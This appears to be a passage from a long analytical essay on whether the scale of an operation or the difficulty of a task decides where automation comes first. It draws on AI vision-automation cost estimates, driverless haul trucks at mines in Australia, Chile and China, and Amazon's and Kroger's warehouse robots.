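The 23% also shouldn't be compared with the 2.4% for full automation, because the 2.4% covers only work where full automation is the cheapest option. For some of the other 8.4 points, full automation might still cost less than using people, but partial automation costs even less.

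When the whole economy shares a system, the newer estimate is instead higher than the older one, at 99.6% against 88%. A likely reason is that the 2024 study used a much steeper cost curve, on which halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as many training images. That would keep some very demanding tasks out of reach even for a national system. The curve is also uncertain above 95% accuracy, where the study had no data, though about 40% of the tasks need more than that.

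### Whether partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, but partial automation nearly disappears when many firms share a system.

Falling prices weaken the claim too, because they have much the same effect as growing scale. In the example above, if both systems cost half as much, full automation would become the best choice at $15 million of pay instead of $30 million. The model allows for computing to get 22% cheaper each year during a system's life, but it estimates what is worth automating at roughly today's prices, so it can't show what will be worth automating in the long run. Engineers' wages and the cost of labelling images may fall more slowly than the price of computing, or not at all, so the total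 cost may not fall as fast as the price of computing.

Partial automation can also be very close to full autonomy. When firms in an industry group share a system and still automate only partially, the system takes over an average of 93.4% of the visual work. If it handles most cases alone and sends the rest to a person, one worker could cover the remaining visual work of about 15, acting as a supervisor. But if the system does most of the work on every case and a person finishes it, every case still needs an operator. The entropy formula gives the same r for both arrangements, so the study's figures can't show how often people would stop looking at individual cases.

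The best arguments for lasting partial automation come from what the model leaves out. In the model, a system is ready to work alone once its accuracy matches a typical worker's. The model omits the cost of proving this to a regulator, the possibility of rare mistakes that are worse than a person's, and supervisors' pay. Adding these would make full automation less attractive, especially for dangerous work. Small employers also can't hire an inspector for only the remaining 7% of the work, so a site that needs someone present for that part may save very little by automating the other 93%.

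The model also holds wages, the amount of work and the list of tasks constant. In practice, a firm might help full automation by changing the task to suit the machine, for instance by redesigning a part so that defects are easier to see. Or it might inspect far more items once inspection is cheap, which could keep people busy with the difficult ones.

### Models that need little training

Both studies assume that a firm fine-tunes a model for each task. General-purpose models that accept written instructions could remove much of the cost of fine-tuning. The 2024 study tested a similar "bare-bones" case, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. In that case, the share worth automating for single firms rose from 23% to 49%. The bakery would still need about 55 bakers to justify the system, and much visual work takes up a small part of the day at a small firm.

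*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compares a detector trained to recognise 100 kinds of object with Gemini Flash 2.5, a general-purpose Google model that needed no training. Labelling images and training the detector cost $11,616 up front, while Gemini cost $0.00025 per image. At these prices, the detector becomes cheaper only after about 55 million images. The detector was much more accurate on familiar objects, at 91.2% against Gemini's 68.5%, but it found no products outside its training categories, where Gemini scored 52.3%.

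The price per image replaces a fixed cost with a cost per use, as a supplier's fee per machine does. The 55 million figure excludes the cost of mistakes. If each image contained one object and each error cost one cent to correct, the trained detector would pay for itself after fewer than five million images. The calculation also includes only $300 of engineering labour, and the whole upfront cost is about one three-hundredth of the engineering bill in the 2026 study. The models and prices are now old, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

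General-purpose models have had trouble with the details that matter in industrial inspection. *InspectVLM* (2025) found that they performed inadequately without further training, which required a large set of expert-labelled images. One cause, according to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), is that many of these models shrink an image before analysing it, which can erase a small defect. A factory looking for hairline cracks may therefore still face the fixed costs that a shop counting boxes can avoid.

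Progress on text tasks is faster and broader. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 text tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Success here means only "minimally sufficient quality", though, and even at 97% someone would have to find the three failures in every hundred tasks.

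Firms that already use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) seem to have avoided much of the cost of training. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams. About 70% of the systems used off-the-shelf models without further training, and teams said that running them cost very little compared with the experts' time. One team with a very large workload fine-tuned its own model because paying per use would have cost too much, as a break-even calculation would predict.

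But 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their output, and 75% of the teams used no formal benchmarks. The cost of checking each result by hand grows with use, while the cost of building a reliable test is fixed, so large users gain more from building one.

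## Haul trucks: the same task at large and small mines

A haul truck in an open-pit mine collects rock from a digger, climbs a ramp to a dump or a processing plant, tips out its load and returns. The trip is much the same at a mine with nine trucks as at one with 400. Mines therefore provide evidence of what owners actually did with the same task at different scales, which the estimates for vision tasks could not.

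### How a driverless haul truck works

The truck follows a route that site staff have programmed into a map, and it finds its position by satellite. Ordinary satellite positioning can be several metres out, so the mine places a receiver at a point that surveyors have measured exactly. The receiver compares its true location with the one the satellites give and sends the correction to every truck by radio. Brundrett (2014) points out in *Industry Analysis of Autonomous Mine Haul Truck Commercialization* that this is affordable in a pit because the area is small. Covering every public road would be a huge job.

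Central software tracks all the vehicles on the site and assigns each truck to a digger and a dump. The trucks detect obstacles with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Most modern trucks already have electronic steering, throttle and brakes, so the system can send commands through the existing controls (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020, *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks*). The site also needs a radio network that reaches every working area, and people in a control room.

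People still drive into the autonomous zone, for example to make repairs. Their vehicles carry positioning equipment that puts a protective "bubble" around them on the trucks' map. A truck that comes too close stops until they have passed. An emergency stop can shut down all the driverless machines nearby.

Besides keeping the public out, a mine's operator can track every vehicle, set the right of way, and even rebuild the roads to suit the sensors. Price and colleagues report that roads for driverless trucks are about 15% wider than usual. For a common Caterpillar model that is 8.3 metres wide, that means 32 to 34 metres instead of 29. The extra width stops objects at the roadside from setting off false alarms. It also makes the pit walls slightly less steep, which generally means digging more waste rock, so making the driving easier adds to the cost of construction.

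### Slow growth, then China

Field tests began in the early 1990s, but commercial use started only in 2008. That year Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, began running 11 driverless trucks at a Codelco copper mine in Chile and five at a Rio Tinto iron ore mine in Australia. Caterpillar started its first trial in 2011 and Hitachi in 2013. By 2020, less than 1% of the main mobile equipment in mines was autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely controlled. Mining Technology attributes the slow start to high capital costs, poor connectivity, old systems and doubts about the return, particularly at smaller mines.

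Growth since then has been much faster. The data firm GlobalData publishes a count of haul trucks each July:

| Date | World | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The 2025 forecast was close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, and the count passed that within a year. China accounted for 95% of the increase between July 2025 and July 2026, while the rest of the world added 99 trucks.

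These figures include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which could run without a driver but may still have one, and GlobalData does not publish the split with its headline count. It is also uncertain how complete the figures are. EACON, the largest Chinese supplier of driverless truck systems, estimates in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that about 6,000 autonomous trucks were active in China alone at the end of June 2026. The trade publication Skillings warns that suppliers' totals mix trucks in service with trucks that are only delivered or under contract. All of these sources show rapid growth in China, but a change as small as 99 trucks could result from how the trucks were counted.

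Of the ten mines that hold 30% of the tracked equipment, which also includes drills and underground machines, seven are in China and three in Australia. Large mines own more of every kind of machine, so this concentration is weak evidence for the scale explanation. A better measure is the share of mines of each size that have converted. The closest available figures come from an EACON press release, Kyodo News PR Wire's *World's First Autonomous Mining IPO Draws Top-Tier Cornerstone Lineup*. EACON's systems are in seven of China's 12 largest open-pit coal mines, and in 19 of the 41 that can produce more than 10 million tonnes a year. If the 12 are among the 41, EACON's systems are in 58% of the largest mines and 41% of the other 29. The difference fits the scale explanation, but with so few mines it could be chance, and all 41 are large, so the figures don't cover small mines.

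Australia's record is harder to reconcile with the difficulty explanation. Driverless trucks have worked there since 2008, but Mining Technology reports an estimate that "well over 10%" of haul trucks are autonomous or ready for autonomy. Most Australian haul trucks probably still have drivers.

### What a mine saves on each truck

Brundrett calculates that a mine running day and night needs 4.2 drivers per truck, assuming two 12-hour shifts, crews that work two weeks on and two weeks off, and an extra 5% to cover holidays and absence. Trucks also lose time when drivers eat, change shifts, and travel to and from the parking area. In his example these interruptions take five hours per truck per day, so seven driverless trucks can do the work of nine with drivers.

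That example comes from Parreira's thesis, *An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system*. Parreira checked a model of manned trucks against four days of data from an unnamed mine in 2010, then simulated the driverless fleet. The simulated gain in productivity was 21.3%. Price and colleagues later cite this figure, by way of Brundrett, as coming from "actual autonomous truck data", which overstates the evidence. They also quote Rio Tinto's estimate that each of its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours longer than a conventional one in 2017. Mines typically schedule a truck for 5,000 to 6,000 hours a year, so that is a gain of 12% to 14%.

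Brundrett estimates that preparing a site for seven driverless trucks costs nearly $7 million. About half is for equipment such as radio stations and servers, and the rest is for services such as installation and training. He assumes that each further group of seven trucks costs half as much to prepare for and needs one more control-room post. A driverless truck costs $5 million and a manned one $4 million, but seven driverless trucks replace nine manned ones, so the total price of the trucks hardly changes. The table divides his estimated net savings over seven years, discounted at 10% a year, by the number of manned trucks replaced.

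| Driver's annual pay | Saving per truck, 9 replaced | Saving per truck, 45 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $0.31 million | $0.62 million |
| $60,000 | $0.85 million | $1.16 million |
| $100,000 | $1.58 million | $1.89 million |
| $150,000 | $2.49 million | $2.80 million |

At the time, drivers earned about $30,000 in Peru, $60,000 to $70,000 in Chile and often $130,000 to $150,000 in the Pilbara, Australia's remote iron ore region. The table excludes the cost of flying drivers to remote mines and housing them there.

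In this model, making the fleet five times as large adds about $0.31 million to the net gain per truck at any wage, while raising pay from $30,000 to $150,000 adds about $2.2 million. Wages matter much more than scale over this range, and even the smallest fleet gains at every wage. If a fleet of any size needs at least the first $7 million and one control-room post, Brundrett's figures imply that it breaks even at about four trucks when pay is $100,000 and seven when pay is $30,000. On these figures, many nine-truck mines should have converted years ago, but they were not the first to do so.

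One reason is that the model covers a mine buying new trucks, so it leaves out the cost of converting or replacing manned trucks that are still good. The new trucks also take about 12 months to reach full use, according to Price and colleagues, while staff program the routes and learn to work around the machines. When the technology was new, Brundrett considered even five to ten years of remaining mine life too short, because the mine would be near closing by the time trials finished. Mines with long lives tend to be big, so the effects of lifetime and fleet size are hard to separate.

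Early installations also depended on the manufacturers' specially trained technicians, and a manufacturer with few technicians had good reason to send them to a customer who might later buy 50 trucks. In that case, the supplier bore part of the fixed cost that kept small mines waiting.

Large companies can also share supervisors between mines. Rio Tinto monitors trucks at several mines, along with its ore trains, from one centre in Perth. A Caterpillar manager quoted by Price and colleagues said in 2018 that staffing had fallen from four and a half people per truck to less than 0.8. If it takes four and a half people to fill one post around the clock, 0.8 people per truck is one post for every five or six trucks, close to the seven that Brundrett assumed.

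Driverless trucks have also produced a lot of safety evidence. Caterpillar reported no lost-time injuries in 27.3 million kilometres over five years. If the kilometres are comparable, the rule of three puts the rate below one lost-time injury per 9.1 million kilometres with 95% confidence. EACON's trucks now drive 61.8 million kilometres a year, so they cover Caterpillar's five-year distance in less than six months. A small quarry that buys the same system can rely on that record.

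### Whether low wages stopped China

High wages do not seem essential to driverless haulage, since China has two thirds of the world's driverless haul trucks and pays its drivers little. GSMA's *5G based Unmanned Green Mine of Jiaozuo Qianye Cement Company* (2022), a case study of one mine, puts the cost of two drivers for one truck at 160,000 yuan a year. That is roughly $12,000 each, less than a tenth of pay in the Pilbara. An industry source in JW Insights' *More Chinese self-driving trucks are expected to hit road* says that running a truck around the clock takes three or four drivers, so the whole crew may cost less than half as much as one Australian driver.

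Setting pay at $12,000 in Brundrett's model raises the break-even fleet to about ten trucks if driverless running saves as much fuel as he assumes, and to about 30 if it saves none. The Chinese fleets are larger than this. EACON had over 3,100 trucks at 38 sites in June 2026, an average of about 80, and one mine had 566. Low wages raise the number of trucks a mine needs to break even, but the mines that converted had enough. This supports the scale explanation, although other things were happening in China over the same years.

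Drivers were scarce. The average Chinese mine driver was over 45, and young people were reluctant to take the job, according to GSMA. TahawulTech's *Huawei invests in unmanned EVs for mining* also describes a severe driver shortage. A mine that can't find enough drivers loses output, so it gains more from automation than the wages it saves.

The Chinese government also pushed for driverless trucks, issuing guidelines in 2020 that set a goal of driverless haulage at large mines by 2025, according to the industry site CNMRA. Commercial use in China began only in 2022, as the magazine The Asset reports, and the fleet almost quadrupled in the year to July 2025. Because the policy targeted large mines, better economics can't explain all of their lead in China. Newer safety rules had less to do with the early growth, since they came after the fleet had passed 2,000 trucks. Revised coal mine regulations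 took effect in February 2026, and guidance from that June, described by EACON, directs large mines to keep extending unmanned operation.

Customers also got a low price. In the first half of 2025, EACON's gross profit was 1.7% of revenue, and it lost 236.5 million yuan overall. It was charging mines little more than the direct cost of the service, while its investors covered research and overheads. At some sites it provides the trucks, so the mine doesn't have to buy them. By the first half of 2026, gross profit had risen to 18.9% of revenue, mainly because more customers were providing their own trucks. The fleet had still nearly doubled in a year.

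Site costs have also fallen. EACON has run trucks over public 4G networks, so a mine doesn't have to build its own 5G network, and it has cut the road width its system needs by more than 20%. These changes should help small mines most. So far, though, its trucks are concentrated at a few sites. Nine of the 38 have more than 100 trucks each and must together hold more than half of the total. The other 29 average about 50 at most, which is still a large fleet for a quarry.

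Chinese coal mines adopted driverless trucks before metal mines did, which EACON attributes to metal mines' harsher conditions and more complex processes, such as blending different ores. EACON had served five metal mines in China by June 2026, including a copper mine in Tibet above 5,000 metres, where it deployed 60 trucks. Worldwide, however, the first commercial driverless trucks hauled copper ore and iron ore. Difficulty may have affected the order within China, but it didn't prevent Chilean and Australian metal mines from adopting driverless trucks where they had enough trucks and high enough wages.

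### Retrofit kits and quarries

Retrofit kits add sensors, computers and controls to trucks that a mine already owns. Large mines use them, including Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine where a converted fleet of 78 trucks has moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). But the kits matter more to small operators, who may be unable to justify buying new trucks.

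In January 2026, EACON began testing a converted Komatsu truck without a safety driver at a Norton Gold Fields mine in Western Australia (EACON, 2026). The truck had already worked for about 20,000 hours. By mid-2026, six trucks with EACON's system were in production at another Norton pit. Six would exceed the break-even fleet that Brundrett's figures imply at Australian wages. It is still doubtful whether the project pays for itself, because EACON intends it as a showcase for other Australian customers and may be willing to bear some of the cost.

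Quarries are a better test, since they do similar hauling on a smaller scale. Heidelberg Materials fitted Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks with Pronto's system at a limestone quarry in Bridgeport, Texas. The trucks moved over two million tons in eight months, according to Equipment World's *Self-Driving Cat, Komatsu Dump Trucks Haul 2M Tons at Heidelberg Quarry* (2026). That is about 8,000 tons a day, roughly a fifth of the output in Parreira's nine-truck example. Heidelberg plans to automate more than 100 trucks in North America, Australia and Europe, and expects to have 30 running by the end of 2026 and the rest by the end of 2028.

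This rollout comes nearly two decades after the first driverless trucks started work in Chile. Limestone isn't obviously harder to haul than copper ore, so the long delay is some of the best evidence that scale matters. In *No swarming yet in trillion-dollar market*, Roberts quotes Pronto's explanation that the established systems were too complex and expensive for small fleets. Pronto has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells the alternative, but the slow uptake at small mines is consistent with it.

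Better technology also played a part. Pronto was founded in 2018, and its kit works across different makes of truck, which the early manufacturers' systems were not designed to do. As with the self-raking reaper, a better machine brought in users who had been too small for the old one. Heidelberg is a large group, so its quarries show only that a small site can go driverless when it belongs to one. An independent quarry with four trucks would be a stricter test, especially if it ran only in the daytime, because each truck would then replace one driver instead of four.

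### Smaller trucks once the driver has gone

Drivers' wages are one reason haul trucks grew so large. A truck needs one driver at a time whether it carries 40 tons or 400, so a mine with bigger trucks pays less in wages per ton of rock. Bigger trucks lose this advantage when they no longer need drivers.

*Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks* (Malykhanov and Vosloo, 2024) describes how the mine-planning firm Whittle Consulting tested this idea in simulation. The firm compared trucks that carry 100 tons with ones that carry 40, in a shallow, a medium and a deep pit. It ran 924 simulations with different numbers of trucks and diggers, then fed the best fleets into a plan for the whole life of the mine. The results are changes in the mine's net present value (its total future profit, with later years discounted) compared with using manned 100-ton trucks.

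| Fleet | Change in the mine's value |
|---|---|
| Manned 40-ton trucks | −9% |
| Driverless 100-ton trucks | +23% |
| Driverless 40-ton trucks | +31% |

Switching to driverless operation changes the better choice of haul truck from large to small. It raises the value of the mine by 23 percentage points with large trucks and by 40 with small ones. Driverless trucks lost 5% of their available time to standby and delays, compared with 20% for manned trucks, according to Construction Equipment's *Bigger is not better with autonomous haulers*. Using more trucks did not cause the expected traffic jams.

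Pronto, whose system is for small and medium trucks, commissioned the study. The mine is fictional, and Roberts points out that the comparison leaves out ultra-class trucks, the largest, which compete with Pronto's approach. Small driverless trucks beat 100-ton driverless ones by only 7%, and a modest change in the assumptions could erase that advantage. Removing drivers from trucks of either size has a larger benefit, which is less sensitive to the assumptions.

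If the result holds, it also makes fleet size a less reliable measure of scale. For the same mine, the simulation tried up to 15 of the large trucks but between 20 and 90 of the small ones. A mine that automates may therefore end up with several times as many trucks while moving the same amount of rock, and anyone counting trucks afterwards would mistake it for a bigger operation. Tonnes moved before the conversion would be a safer measure.

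### Diggers keep their operators

A person usually still operates the machine that loads a driverless truck. Price and colleagues name diggers as the next big hurdle for mining automation. A driverless digger must fill each truck without overloading it and avoid slipping off the ledge it stands on. The rock in front of it also changes shape with every scoop, whereas a haul road stays much the same from one trip to the next. Heidelberg, for example, is preparing to run more than 100 driverless trucks but is only about to test an autonomous wheel loader, at one sand and gravel pit in Germany.

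Trucks and diggers at the same mine share an owner, a site and wages, but they differ in scale as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not be the only reason for this delay. Parreira's example has nine trucks and two diggers. At 4.2 people per machine, driverless trucks remove 38 driving jobs, while driverless diggers would remove eight. One digger operator's wage is spread over the loads of four or five trucks, so a mine gains less from automating a digger even if the technology costs the same.

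Drills help separate the two explanations. A mine generally has far fewer drills than trucks, so if numbers alone mattered, drills should have lagged too. But *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the manufacturer Epiroc won an order worth 380 million Swedish kronor for fully autonomous drill rigs in Africa. Drilling holes for explosives is precise, repetitive work in a planned pattern, which is much easier to automate than digging through broken rock. Since drills have been automated despite their small numbers, small numbers probably aren't the main reason that diggers still have operators.

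Codelco started using semi-autonomous underground loaders in 2004, four years before it started using driverless trucks. Loading was among the first mining jobs to be partly automated, but more than 20 years later it is still behind haulage in replacing operators.

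## Warehouses: easy and hard tasks at the same scale

Amazon does several different jobs in its warehouses, all on an enormous scale. Comparing them varies the task while the scale stays similar, the opposite of comparing large and small mines. If scale alone decided where automation comes first, Amazon should have automated these jobs at about the same time.

Amazon's robot fleet began in 2012, when the company paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, a start-up whose low, wheeled robots bring shelves to workers (Fortune, 2025). Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, when the fleet worked at more than 300 sites (Ticong, *Amazon's Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*, 2025). More recent totals are vague. *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) suggests that Amazon may have 1.5 million robots, about as many as it has employees.

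Most of these robots only carry things. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president in Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica that the company had only a few thousand arms that grasp products or packages. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026, according to a Chinese report on the interview, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026).

### From shelf to loading dock

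The table lists warehouse tasks in the sequence a customer's order goes through them. Nearly all the figures come from Amazon, several of them through an outside analysis by BTW Media.

| Step | Machine | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Storing items on shelves | Vulcan Stow, a robotic arm | Six in a 2025 pilot in Spokane, with 30 more planned |
| Moving shelves | Wheeled drive units | Most of over a million robots, October 2026 |
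| Picking items from shelves | Vulcan Pick, a robotic arm | One station, in a trial that ended in March 2025 |
| Packing | Machines that make custom packages | More than 120 in over 20 centres, undated |
| Sorting packages | Robin, a robotic arm | Dozens of warehouses, 2024 |
| Taking carts to the loading dock | Proteus, a wheeled robot | 25 American centres, 2026 |

Moving shelves is the clearest case of full autonomy. Nobody drives or watches an individual drive unit, though people look after the floor as a whole. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon that studied what goes wrong on these floors. Products fall off shelves, drive units break down, and dirt covers the markers that robots use to find their position. Workers must then close off part of the floor to enter safely, which delays other robots. The project's actual rates are disguised, so it gives no supervision ratio.

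People still do most of the storing and picking, and they pack many of the orders. Amazon describes its sorting arms as handling "packages packed by human workers". Proteus takes carts as far as the dock, so loading the truck is a separate job.

Amazon says robots play a role in 75% of its orders. BTW Media points out that this is different from completing 75% of them without people. A robot may bring the shelf to a person, who then picks, checks and packs the order.

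### Why shelves were easier than their contents

A drive unit slides under a shelf, lifts it and follows a route that central software has planned. It finds its position by reading coded markers on the floor, and Amazon keeps people out of the area while the robots are running. The shelves, called pods, all have the same kind of base. The robot does the same thing whether a pod holds books or shampoo, because it never touches the contents. As at the mines, the owner made the task easier by controlling the space around the machine.

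Proteus shows how much that control matters. It also moves goods around Amazon's buildings, but it has to avoid people, and it works at far fewer sites than the older drives. In June 2026, Amazon unveiled an upgraded version that responds to conversational instructions (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). According to BTW Media, this version is still in a laboratory pilot, and Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Proteus's later start must explain some of the gap in the number of sites, but it has the same owner and does the same basic job as the older drives.

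To pick an item, the robot has to handle whatever is on the shelf. A pod is about a metre wide and 2.5 metres tall, with dozens of fabric compartments, and a typical compartment holds between two and eight items. Elastic bands across the front stop the items falling out when the pod moves. Amazon also spreads its stock almost at random among the pods, so that several stations are less likely to need the same pod at once. This makes the drives' task easier, but it means the arms face a different mix of items in every compartment.

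*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues at Amazon, describes the resulting problems. The item the robot needs may be behind or underneath another. A suction cup needs a clear, fairly flat surface, but many items have only a narrow edge facing forwards. Pulling one item out can drag its neighbour along by friction. Gravity tends to hold the other items down when a robot lifts one straight up from a box, but it makes loose items fall out of the front of a shelf. Some products also look almost identical, such as black and white versions of the same earbuds.

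Soft items are another problem because they change shape when the robot pushes them. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft toy that caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and fell to the floor. The robot's force sensors couldn't easily distinguish this from a normal insertion.

Researchers had identified much of this difficulty years earlier, so it wasn't invented to explain the delay. At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in 2015, robots picked items from lightly filled shelves. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) warned that real warehouses pack their shelves much more tightly, and that robots would have to push things aside while knowing little about what they were touching. At the next contest, the winning robot handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner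 of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016).

Amazon could make picking easier by storing less on each shelf, but then it would need more space. It has redesigned storage in some buildings with a system called Sequoia, which started in Houston in 2023 and brings containers to workers at a comfortable height. People still find and take out the items that customers ordered, and then a robotic arm called Sparrow gathers what is left into full containers.

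### How well the storing robot works

The storing robot uses separate tools for what a person does with two hands. One arm pulls the elastic bands aside. Another pushes items over with a thin metal plank to make space and feeds the new item in with small conveyor belts on its gripper. Amazon wanted the robot to handle 80% of items, at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day.

Hudson and colleagues report that robots had stored over 500,000 items in a working warehouse. In the latest 100,000 attempts, 85.9% succeeded. Another 9.3% failed harmlessly, with the item still in the gripper and ready for another try. The remaining 4.8% caused a defect, usually an item falling to the floor. In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243.

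These results also measure difficulty independently of when automation arrived. The robot succeeded 90.7% of the time when it put an item into a space that was already free, but 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside. The defect rate rose from 3.6% to 9.7%. The machine, owner and building were the same in both cases, so scale cannot explain the gap.

The robots still need a person to take items out of delivery containers, check them for damage, remove any that are unsuitable, such as liquids, and put the rest on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots. Each robot stores 224 items an hour, so the three store 672 for every hour of that person's time, almost three times what someone stores by hand.

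That comparison leaves out the work of fixing the robots' mistakes. At the reported rates, each robot would drop or damage something about ten times an hour, so three robots would cause an incident about every two minutes. If each incident took a worker two minutes to sort out, the three robots would need a second person full time, and output would fall to 336 items per hour of human work. This is still 38% better than storing by hand, before counting maintenance, but a much smaller gain than the robot's speed suggests. Hudson and colleagues say that expanding the system will require a disproportionate focus on reducing defects.

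The order of automation also depends partly on what is hard for people, which neither explanation takes into account. Amazon wants its robots to fill the highest and lowest rows, where people have to climb a ladder or crouch, rather than do only the work that is easiest for a machine. The paper estimates that giving robots just the top rows would make human workers 4.5% faster overall.

### How often the picking robot needs help

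The picking trial ran in one warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday. Before sending a pod to the robot, software examined photographs of the compartment to judge whether the robot could identify, reach and grip the item. If not, the software sent the request straight to a person. Park and colleagues say the system handles up to 80% of customer requests.

Between January and March, 6,561 requests passed this check and reached the robot. Once the pod arrived, the robot found no safe way to pick the item in 19.4% of cases, and these went to people too. It tried to pick 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690.

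The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts, but completed only 71.5% of the requests that reached it. If the earlier check let through 80% of all requests, the robot would have completed about 57% of the total. Amazon claims on its British website that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products, but that claim is about which items the robot can handle at all, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure.

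The photograph check did much to limit how often the robot needed help. Before Amazon introduced it, the robot failed to find a safe pick for more than 60% of requests. Much of the robot's good record therefore comes from choosing easier work. That is sensible engineering, but people still have to be there to do the rest.

Helping a warehouse robot also takes more work than helping a driverless car. A Waymo agent can answer a question in seconds and let the car continue. When Vulcan can't pick an item, a drive robot has to carry the whole pod to another station, where a person does the pick from the beginning. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion.

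Robin, which sorts packages, also uses suction, but its task is easier because it can take whichever package looks easiest and the products are already boxed or bagged. BTW Media reports a success rate of 98% over more than 200 million packages. Amazon put this sorting arm into dozens of warehouses while it was still testing an arm for crowded shelves in one, as the difficulty explanation predicts.

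### Whether scale is really the same

These comparisons favour the difficulty explanation only if automating the hard jobs would save enough to be worthwhile. For storing, it clearly would. Amazon's workers put items on shelves by hand more than 14 billion times a year, according to Hudson and colleagues. At 243 items an hour, that is about 58 million hours of work, or 32,000 full-time jobs of 1,800 hours a year. It is hard to believe that Amazon has kept people in this job because automating it would save too little labour to repay the cost of development.

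However, counting robots exaggerates the difference between the jobs. A robot arm that stores 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day stores about 1.6 million a year, so fewer than 9,000 arms could do all of Amazon's storing. They would make up less than 1% of a fleet with a million drives. The number of items handled without a person would be a better measure of progress.

Scale can also make a hard task easier. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on more than 394,000 picks to predict which package the Robin arm was most likely to lift successfully. In a later test with about 1.16 million picks per method, the best version of the model succeeded 93.7% of the time, compared with 92.3% for a simpler rule. At a million picks a day, that improvement would prevent about 14,500 failures daily.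 At 1,000 picks a day, it would prevent about 15, and the savings might not cover one engineer's salary.

Even so, Amazon's scale doesn't guarantee success. In October 2025 it introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using the system, though it would keep using the underlying technology, according to an update to the company's announcement, Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (2025).

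We can't tell from Amazon's record what a small company would do, because Amazon already does every major warehouse job at enormous scale. Automating shelf-moving might be profitable in a building with 20 workers, or only in one with 500, and Amazon would have done it either way. The evidence is also rather one-sided, since Amazon's employees built the robots, ran the trials and wrote the papers, and the company doesn't publish what the robots cost. The detailed results date from early 2025, so the current machines may be considerably better.

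### Other companies' warehouses

The best test of scale would compare how many small and large warehouses have automated the same job. The market figures that BTW Media collects measure spending and sales instead. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that orders for warehouse automation rose 7% in 2025, with much of the activity coming from a few large projects by retailers such as Amazon and Walmart. Symbotic, which sells automated systems, had about $22.5 billion of work on order, largely tied to Walmart. These figures suggest that big companies dominate the biggest projects, but big companies would spend more even if companies of every size automated at the same rate.

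Standard products may bring automation to smaller buyers. AutoStore had sold more than 1,950 robotic storage systems in over 65 countries by the end of 2025. Its customers share the cost of development, as buyers of driverless mining trucks do, but each still pays for its own equipment.

### Kroger and Ocado

Kroger, the largest American grocer, tried to buy this kind of automation from a specialist. In 2018 it partnered with Ocado, a British grocery technology company, to build warehouses where robots would pick and pack delivery orders (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The original plan was for 20 warehouses, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*.

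Kroger had eight automated warehouses open in November 2025, when it announced that it would close three of them in January. The three were in Groveland, Florida (opened June 2021), Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin (June 2022) and Frederick, Maryland (June 2023), according to Supply Chain Dive. Kroger also cancelled a planned warehouse in Charlotte but still intended to open one in Phoenix, according to Particle News. It expected to write off about $2.6 billion, as Mistry reports in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*, and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, according to Chain Store Age.

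Kroger closed some of its automated warehouses and moved more of the work to its stores, so in some areas people again fill orders that a warehouse had automated. *Kroger closing automated fulfillment centers in Wisconsin, two other states* (Durbin, 2025) reports that Kroger found filling orders from stores faster and cheaper. The closed warehouses had run for two and a half to four and a half years, and five others with Ocado's technology stayed open, so a basic failure of the robots is unlikely to explain the closures.

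Too few orders may be the reason. An automated warehouse costs much the same to own whether it is busy or half empty. Kroger's online sales had grown faster than sales at its existing stores in nearly every quarter since early 2022 but remained unprofitable. National growth doesn't mean each warehouse had enough customers nearby. Some smaller sites that forwarded orders from the large warehouses had also closed. According to Value the Markets' *Kroger is closing 3 of its e-commerce fulfillment facilities*, a Kroger spokesperson said these sites "did not meet the benchmarks we set for success". The spokesperson didn't specify whether those benchmarks concerned orders, costs or something else.

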